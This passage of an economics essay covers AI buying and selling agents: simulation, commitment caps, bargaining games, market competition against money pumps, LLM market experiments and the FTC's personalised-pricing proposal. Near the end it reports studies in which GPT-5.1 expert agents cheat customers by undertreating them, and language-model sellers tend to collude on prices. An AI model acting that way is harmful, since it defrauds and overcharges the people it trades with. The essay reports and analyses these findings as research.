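So far, the simulator has learned the other player's exact action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* studies a weaker simulator, which learns only the probability of each action the other player might take.

This change can undo the benefits of simulation. In the paper's trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, which earns a $40,000 profit that they split. The robot may instead steal her money, and Alice can pay $2,000 to analyse it first. A robot that is honest 99% of the time would still be worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to submit one that is always honest. He can lower that rate to 83.3%, where Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is zero. But then Alice can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't analyse the robot. She doesn't lend either, because a robot she hasn't analysed would steal from her.

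Cooperation returns if Alice can also trust the robot partially, which offers a smaller profit and risks a smaller loss. Bob then has to keep the robot honest about 88% of the time, because at a lower rate she would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. This leaves Alice enough profit to pay for the analysis if it is cheap.

Another theorem covers games in which the simulated player sees the other's move before replying, as a buyer sees a posted price. In these games, costly simulation of this weaker kind adds no equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The simulated player can respond as harshly as possible to every move except one, and make even that one barely worthwhile. The simulator then gets only what it could have guaranteed itself without simulating, so it has no reason to pay for the simulation. An agent with a $41 cap leaves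 the seller in much the same position. If mapping the agent cost $2, the seller would lose money by doing it.

The theorem assumes that the simulated player never gives a reply when another would be better for both sides. Refusing $99 breaks this assumption, since accepting would give the seller $59 and the buyer $1. But a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion for the $100 buyer. If the item would have sold without mapping, the two sides already share the full $60, and mapping can only move money between them. Both can gain from mapping only if they might otherwise have failed to trade.

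Randomising can also make a cap less wasteful. Suppose the agent always accepts $70, and accepts a higher price p with a probability just below 30/(p − 40). It accepts $80 slightly less than three-quarters of the time and $100 slightly less than half the time. A seller with a cost of $40 then earns an average of just under $30 at any price above $70, so it still does best to charge $70. But if a seller asks for $99 because it never tested the agent, the sale goes through about half the time. A seller whose cost is $80 can also ask for $100, a price at which the buyer breaks even, and earn about $10 on average, whereas a strict cap would rule out any sale.

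This rule needs random numbers that the seller can't predict. A seller who could predict them would charge $100 whenever the agent was going to accept that price. In other games, unpredictability helps both sides. Suppose Bob would keep the profits from a joint project behind a password. If Alice can simulate the exact password he would choose, he won't join the project, because she would steal the money. If she can learn only that he picks passwords at random, the project can go ahead.

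Bidders in auctions can use a related method. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) analyses a bidder that commits to a bidding strategy, knowing that the seller will use its bids to calculate the most profitable minimum price. The bidder can adjust its low bids so that a high minimum earns the seller no more than a low one. With a slight further change, the low minimum earns the seller strictly more.

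### Agents that demand a minimum share

An owner who buys many different things can't easily choose a dollar cap for each. In Xie's model of sales between AI agents, the owner instead requires the buying agent to keep a minimum share of its estimate of an item's value. If the agent's estimate is m and the required share is σ, its cap is (1 − σ)m. With an estimate of $100 and a required share of 30%, the cap is $70. The rule is a commitment because the owner can't easily override it once the agent has received its information.

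The seller's software may follow a fairness rule of its own and promise to leave the buyer a share η of the value by the seller's estimate. The sale then goes through only if

(1 − η) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) × buyer's estimate.

Agreeing on the share doesn't guarantee a sale. If both sides set it at 30% but the seller estimates the item's value at $110 and the buyer at $100, the seller asks for $77 and the buyer will pay at most $70. Proof that the seller followed its rule wouldn't help, because they disagree about the item's value.

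A seller who knows the required share but is unsure of the buyer's estimate will charge one of the possible caps. If the estimate is either $60 or $100, the caps are $42 and $70. When supply is free, the seller charges $70 if the chance of the higher estimate is above 60%, and $42 otherwise. An agent with the $100 estimate keeps $30 if the price is $70 and $58 if it is $42, so it can keep more than the share it demands when its estimate is secret.

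A buyer that requires a high share of the surplus misses some worthwhile purchases, so its owner would rather not demand more than necessary. Xie examines a game in which the buyer's owner chooses a strict or a lenient share, while the seller decides whether its software may charge the higher price or must keep to the lower one. Their best choices can form a cycle. If the seller allows the higher price, the owner does better with a strict share. The seller then does better keeping to the lower price. Once it does, the owner does better with a lenient share, and the seller has reason to allow the higher price again. With such a cycle, each side has to choose at random.

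A seller can change this outcome by proving that its pricing is restrained. In Xie's numerical example, an item is worth $1 or $3, and the buyer's owner can demand 5% or 25% of the item's value. If the seller can't prove how its software sets prices, it prices flexibly and the buyer's owner demands 25%. If the seller can prove this, it keeps to the lower price and the buyer's owner demands only 5%. The seller's payoff is then 29% higher, before subtracting the cost of the proof.

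However, the example is sensitive to its assumption that a strict policy costs the buyer's owner 22.3 cents in configuration and mistaken refusals. With Xie's other figures unchanged, both sides switch only if this cost is between about 22.0 and 22.8 cents. Below that range, the buyer stays strict even when the seller proves its restraint, and above it, the buyer is lenient from the start.

### When both sides choose their agents

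*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their AI agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the surplus. Economists have long known that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. An employer can choose only from the human negotiators available and has limited influence over what they want. Designers can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely, and Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus.

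A small version of the game shows how. The item is again worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $40. Two flexible agents settle on $70. Either owner can choose a tough agent instead, which holds out for a price $15 better than that:

| | Flexible seller | Seller that refuses less than $85 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible buyer | $30 each | buyer $15, seller $45 |
| Buyer that refuses more than $55 | buyer $45, seller $15 | no sale |

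If both agents are flexible, either owner could gain an extra $15 by switching to a tough one. An owner facing a tough agent does better with a flexible one, which gets $15 instead of nothing. When neither owner can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses a tough agent half the time. A quarter of the sales then fail, and each side gains $22.50 on average, compared with $30 if both were flexible.

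Bargaining between two committed sides can go better than this. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models players who take a loss if they back down from their demands. Players who are familiar with each other agree immediately. As the loss from backing down becomes very large, the model predicts a single outcome, the Kalai bargaining solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion.

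An agent can also get a lower price by accident. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh showing that systematic gaps between what agents choose and what their users want can change the demand that sellers face and lower market prices. Users may gain more from the lower prices than they lose from their agents' mistakes.

The game in the table has the structure of Chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* notes that in such games, subsidised simulation removes both the equilibrium that favours the simulator and the one in which both sides choose at random. If the seller always reads the buyer's agent first, the buyer's owner chooses the tough agent, the seller gives way, and every sale goes through at $55. The seller makes $15, less than the $22.50 it averaged when neither side could see the other's choice. It would do better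 to publish its own agent's rule and let the buyer read it.

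## When does competition make the exploiter's knowledge worthless?

A buyer who can turn to a second seller doesn't need a cap to get a good price. Suppose two sellers can each supply the item for $40, and both know the buyer would pay $100. If the first asks for $100, the second can ask for $99 and make $59. The first then does better by asking for $98, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is at or near $40, since neither will sell below that. The buyer keeps all or almost all of the $60 surplus.

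The buyer's valuation has no effect on this price, however high or foolish it is. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives the example of someone who values an apple at $10 million because they think eating one will save their life. The paper points out that this mistake costs the buyer nothing, because a competitive market sells apples to everyone at the same price. If the same person thinks that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the mistake becomes very expensive.

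Competition between bookmakers works the same way. The storm bettor will pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that returns $1. A rival can offer the pair for $1.08, and another for $1.05, until the price is $1 and the sure profit is gone. The rivals don't need to notice the contradiction. If some compete to sell storm tickets and others no-storm tickets, and they all think the chance of a storm is 55%, the two prices will fall to about 55 and 45 cents.

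Competition can also protect an agent whose beliefs are coherent but wrong, such as the one that sold tickets for 50 cents on an event with a 70% chance. If two bettors know the true chance and the agent sells to the higher bidder, they will bid the price up to about 70 cents.

### A theorem about money pumps in markets

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general result of this kind for consumers who trade over time. The consumers can have any time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each period. Their preferences can change from one period to the next, and they can have any beliefs, right or wrong, about how they will behave later. In a competitive equilibrium, supply equals demand in every market and each consumer does what she believes is best for her. The theorem is that no consumer in such an equilibrium completes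 a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with.

Laibson illustrates it with a consumer who cares twice as much about spending today as about spending on any later day. Suppose she has $300 to spend on Monday, $200 on Tuesday and $100 on Wednesday. On Monday she gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight, and she wrongly expects to feel the same way on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, she gives it twice the weight of Wednesday. A monopolist can profit by selling her one plan on Monday and a different one on Tuesday:

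| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |
| One arbitrageur, after Monday's trade | $291 | $146 | $146 | $583 |
| One arbitrageur, after Tuesday's trade | $291 | $184 | $92 | $567 |
| Competing arbitrageurs, after Monday's trade | $300 | $150 | $150 | $600 |
| Competing arbitrageurs, after Tuesday's trade | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |

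She accepts the monopolist's offers because each seems no worse than what she has, and she ends up with less money on all three days. When arbitrageurs compete, they offer better terms, until a dollar on one day exchanges for a dollar on another. She still changes her mind on Tuesday, but this only takes her back to where she started.

Trades at market prices exchange things of equal value, so her holdings are worth the same after any number of trades. If she ended up with less on some days and no more on any other, they would be worth less. That could happen only if prices moved against her between trades, and other traders who saw such a move coming would trade on it until it disappeared.

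The theorem covers people whose preferences change over time, but not an agent whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment, because no utility function can represent a cycle. Competition still reduces such an agent's losses. If rival companies compete to switch it among three phone plans, the fee per switch falls from $1 to whatever a switch costs them. If that is 5 cents, the agent pays $15 for 300 switches instead of $300.

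The agent is still $15 poorer, although nobody has made a profit from it. An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), deals with such transaction costs. A series of trades that loses a consumer money is almost always impossible without these costs, and is plausible with them only if consumers are wrong about their own future behaviour. If the consumer in the table pays $1 for each exchange, she loses about $2 by moving money to Wednesday and then back. If she had known she would move it back, she wouldn't have paid the first dollar. An AI agent that starts each session without a record of earlier ones could easily make this mistake.

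The theorem requires time-separable preferences, so it doesn't cover consumers for whom spending on one day changes the value of spending on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative condition, effective consistency, under which trading in a market also can't make a consumer with changing tastes poorer.

Even when the theorem holds, trading can be a mistake. Suppose the consumer starts with $250, $200 and $150 to spend on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. On Monday she arranges to spend $300 that day and $150 on each of the others, and on Tuesday she moves $50 from Wednesday to Tuesday. She ends up with $300, $200 and $100. The total is still $600, but on any of the three days she would prefer the original plan. Laibson shows that this can happen even if she foresees what she will do on Tuesday.

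### Buyers who copy other buyers

The consumers in Laibson and Yariv's theorem always do what seems best to them at market prices. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study buyers who follow a cruder rule. Each looks at somebody who has already bought a lottery ticket, and buys one if that person did well. If a ticket costs $70 and pays $100 half the time, half of these buyers will see a winner and buy, and they will lose $20 each on average.

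Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this exploitation can continue in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Suppose a trader buys a worthless token for $1 and sells it for $2. A newcomer sees the profit, buys the token for $3 and sells it for $4. This continues until nobody else wants to buy, and the last owner loses everything they paid. A rival seller could offer an equally worthless token for less, but these buyers wouldn't want it because they haven't seen anyone profit from it.

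The traders' gains come entirely from later buyers, so the traders together can't take more than the money those buyers bring to the market. Losses to the money pump were limited in the same way.

### Where competition gives less protection

Rivals are rarely as close as two sellers of the same item with the same cost. Suppose the buyer values one seller's item at v and a rival's version at w. The rival's cost is k, and buying from the rival instead costs the buyer s in time or trouble. The rival's best offer is to sell at cost, which leaves the buyer w − k − s. If that is positive, the first seller has to leave the buyer at least as much, so the most it can charge is

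v − (w − k − s).

If the rival's best offer would leave the buyer nothing, the seller can charge v. For the $100 buyer and a seller with a cost of $40, the results are:

| The buyer's alternative | Highest price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $60 |
| The same item from a rival with a cost of $40 | $40 | $0 |
| The same item from a rival with a cost of $55 | $55 | $15 |
| A version worth $80 to the buyer, which costs a rival $40 | $60 | $20 |
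| The same item from a rival with a cost of $40, but switching costs the buyer $30 | $70 | $30 |

The seller can still use what it knows in the last two cases, but it needs to know how much the buyer prefers its item to the rival's, or how much trouble switching would be. It could find out by offering copies of the agent a choice between the two sellers at various prices.

Some buyers have no good alternative for a while, and personal data can reveal who they are. *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) gives examples of pricing that would raise legal concerns in the US if the company didn't disclose it. In one, a hotel charges more because its data suggest that a guest is travelling to a funeral. In another, a rideshare company charges more because a user has none of its competitors' apps. In a third, a shop raises the price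 on its website when the customer is already in one of its stores.

Search costs can hurt buyers more than the formula suggests. Suppose two sellers charge $40, and a buyer who has reached the first must spend $5 to get a quote from the second. The first seller can charge up to $45 without losing the sale, and the second can do the same to buyers who reach it first. Once both charge $45, each can charge $50, and so on until the price reaches $100. Economists call this the Diamond paradox, after Peter Diamond, and the result holds even if the second quote costs 5 cents.

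A shopping agent can escape the paradox by asking several sellers for quotes at once, which is easy for software. But a seller that has learned how the agent behaves also knows whether it compares prices. The seller can charge $40 to agents that do and $100 to those that don't. The FTC expects companies to estimate whether a customer is likely to comparison shop, as well as how much they would pay.

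Comparing more sellers helps less if the buyer judges their products badly. Laibson presents a model in which buyers make random errors about how good each deal is. If the errors follow a normal distribution, increasing the number of competitors from 10 to 1,000 reduces the sellers' markup by about half, and increasing it from 10 to a million reduces the markup by about two-thirds. If the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, the markup is inversely proportional to the number of sellers. An AI agent that makes smaller errors would reduce the markup directly.

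Companies can also compete on the price that buyers look at and make their money on one that buyers ignore. Laibson found a printer for $29.99 that would use $2,400 of ink over four years at the recommended rate of printing. He cites a survey in which only 3% of printer buyers knew the ink cost per page when they bought.

Competition can't easily remove such charges. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, half the customers unknowingly run up $90 in fees, and the other half spend $10 of effort avoiding them. Fees bring in $45 per customer on average, so competing banks charge only $55 for the account. The first group pays $145 and the second $65, including the effort. A new bank could charge a flat $100 and warn everyone about the other banks' fees, but customers who understood the warning would do better to stay with their old bank and avoid its fees. Laibson calls this the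 "curse of education".

Finally, rivals may not compete at all. Two sellers who buy the same report on an agent's valuations still have a reason to undercut each other, but if they let the same pricing system choose both prices, it can set each at $100. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the FTC had found grocers, clothing companies and others using outside firms to help individualise their online prices. This shows that shared suppliers exist, but not that they keep prices high.

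Sellers can also avoid undercutting without sharing anything. If two of them take turns selling to the buyer at $100 every week, each makes an average of $30 a week. A seller who undercuts at $99 makes $59 that week, but if the rival responds by charging $40 from then on, the undercutter loses the $30 a week it was making. Patient sellers will therefore keep the price at $100. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which language-model sellers tended to collude in this way.

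Unequal knowledge among companies can also hurt consumers. The FTC cites work by Rhodes and Zhou showing that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can.

### Simulated markets with AI agents

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested what happens when sellers respond to buyers' assistants. They simulated a car rental market much like the bank example. Six sellers listed a daily rate near $70, below their cost of $80, and made up the difference with two fees. They charged up to $15 for refuelling, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves, and up to $12 for an add-on selected by default, which renters or their assistants could cancel online. Language models played the renters, the assistants and the sellers.

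Each market had 200 renters, half of whom got an assistant. Huang and Xiao compared each market with copies in which nobody got one, and with copies in which the sellers couldn't change their terms. Across 30 markets, assistants that could cancel the add-on themselves saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers' terms were fixed and $8.70 when sellers could respond, so users kept nearly two-thirds of the gain. Sellers responded by raising the daily rate by about $4.40 and cutting their fees.

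Lower bills accounted for $5.00 of the $8.70. The other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for a taxi. Sellers have much less reason to compete away the $3.70, because they also gain from the extra rentals.

Huang and Xiao had expected renters without assistants to pay for the others' savings, as the naive bank customers do. A simpler simulation with fixed rules predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the language-model markets they paid only 38 cents more, and the difference could be due to chance. The lower fees offset the higher rate. The result depended on how the sellers behaved. When the sellers' pricing software, rather than the language models, set the fees, the fees disappeared after the assistants arrived, and all renters bought at an all-inclusive price.

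The simulated renters read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field studies find that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers do. But they often failed to act, and cancelled the add-on in time in only 36% of rentals, compared with 97% when an assistant could cancel for them. The sellers never knew which renters had assistants, so the experiment doesn't show what sellers would have done with detailed knowledge of each agent.

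Erlei and Meub found that competition can lower prices without protecting buyers from fraud. In their markets, four experts and four customers, all played by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the experts could tell which. Fixing the problem was worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both.

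A careful customer would compare an expert's markups on the two treatments. Suppose experts have to charge for the treatment they actually give. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes 1 on either, so has no reason to give the wrong one. An expert who charges 3 and 5 looks cheaper, but loses 1 on every expensive treatment, so will give everyone the cheap one. Customers gain an average of 5 from the first expert and 2 from the second.

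The GPT-5.1 customers looked at how low the prices were, not at the markups. Prices fell over the rounds and most customers took part, but experts with the default instructions or a selfish goal kept cheating them. Letting customers recognise experts who had cheated them before made little difference. Telling the experts to care about total welfare or equality mostly stopped them from giving customers too little treatment.

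Better advice for buyers can weaken price competition. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, analyse a mathematical model with three products of different quality, each sold at one price to everyone. An assistant shows each customer the two that suit them best. The middle product appears beside a better one for some customers and beside a worse one for others. Cutting its price to win the second group would also lower the price for the first, so the seller may prefer to keep it high. An agent that chooses for the customer can also cause prices to rise, because it gives full weight to quality differences that people tend to overlook. The worst product then puts less pressure on the prices of the others.

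### Rules on personalised pricing

The FTC published its proposal on 19 August 2026. The FTC defines personalised pricing as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual consumer is willing to spend, which is price discrimination based on a known or estimated valuation. Congress has not given the agency the power to ban the practice in all circumstances, so the FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

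Under the proposal, companies should disclose personalised prices wherever customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. They should clearly state that the price is personalised, the basis for it, and the types of data used. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably be misleading. A company would probably disclose enough if it accurately explained that it had estimated a customer's willingness to pay from her earlier purchases on the same account. It could then charge her the full estimate. The FTC takes no position on whether some personalised prices are unfair even when companies disclose them.

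The statement would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company broke an existing law. The FTC accepted public comments until 25 September 2026.

Disclosure protects buyers mainly by prompting them to shop elsewhere. The FTC expects informed customers to choose another retailer, browse privately, or not buy. A shopping agent could do any of these quickly if its owner told it to look for the notice. But a guest travelling to a funeral in a town with one hotel would probably pay even after learning that the price was personalised.

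A ban on personalized pricing applies even when the buyer has no alternative. New Jersey's recently passed Fair Price Protection Act, for example, prohibits companies from using personal data to set or vary the prices of groceries and certain household goods, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026).

Both measures restrict the use of known valuations much more directly than the use of contradictions. A company could charge everyone the same $1 to switch phone plans and still make most of its money from agents with cyclic preferences. A bookmaker could offer the same two storm tickets at the same prices to every user of a model that overprices both. Neither would be setting personalised prices, so the proposal would not require them to disclose anything.

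Offline mapping may also fall outside rules that depend on personal data. A seller can question a public copy of a model without any information about a particular customer. If the seller then charges more to every shopper who uses that model, a regulator would have to decide whether a shopper's choice of agent counts as personal data.

The general ban on unfair practices could still apply to a money pump. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A money pump causes a loss and provides no benefit, so the argument would be about whether the owner could reasonably have avoided the loss. The company would point out that the agent agreed to every trade. The owner could reply that each trade looked harmless, and that only someone who had studied the agent would have known the trades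 would add up to a loss.
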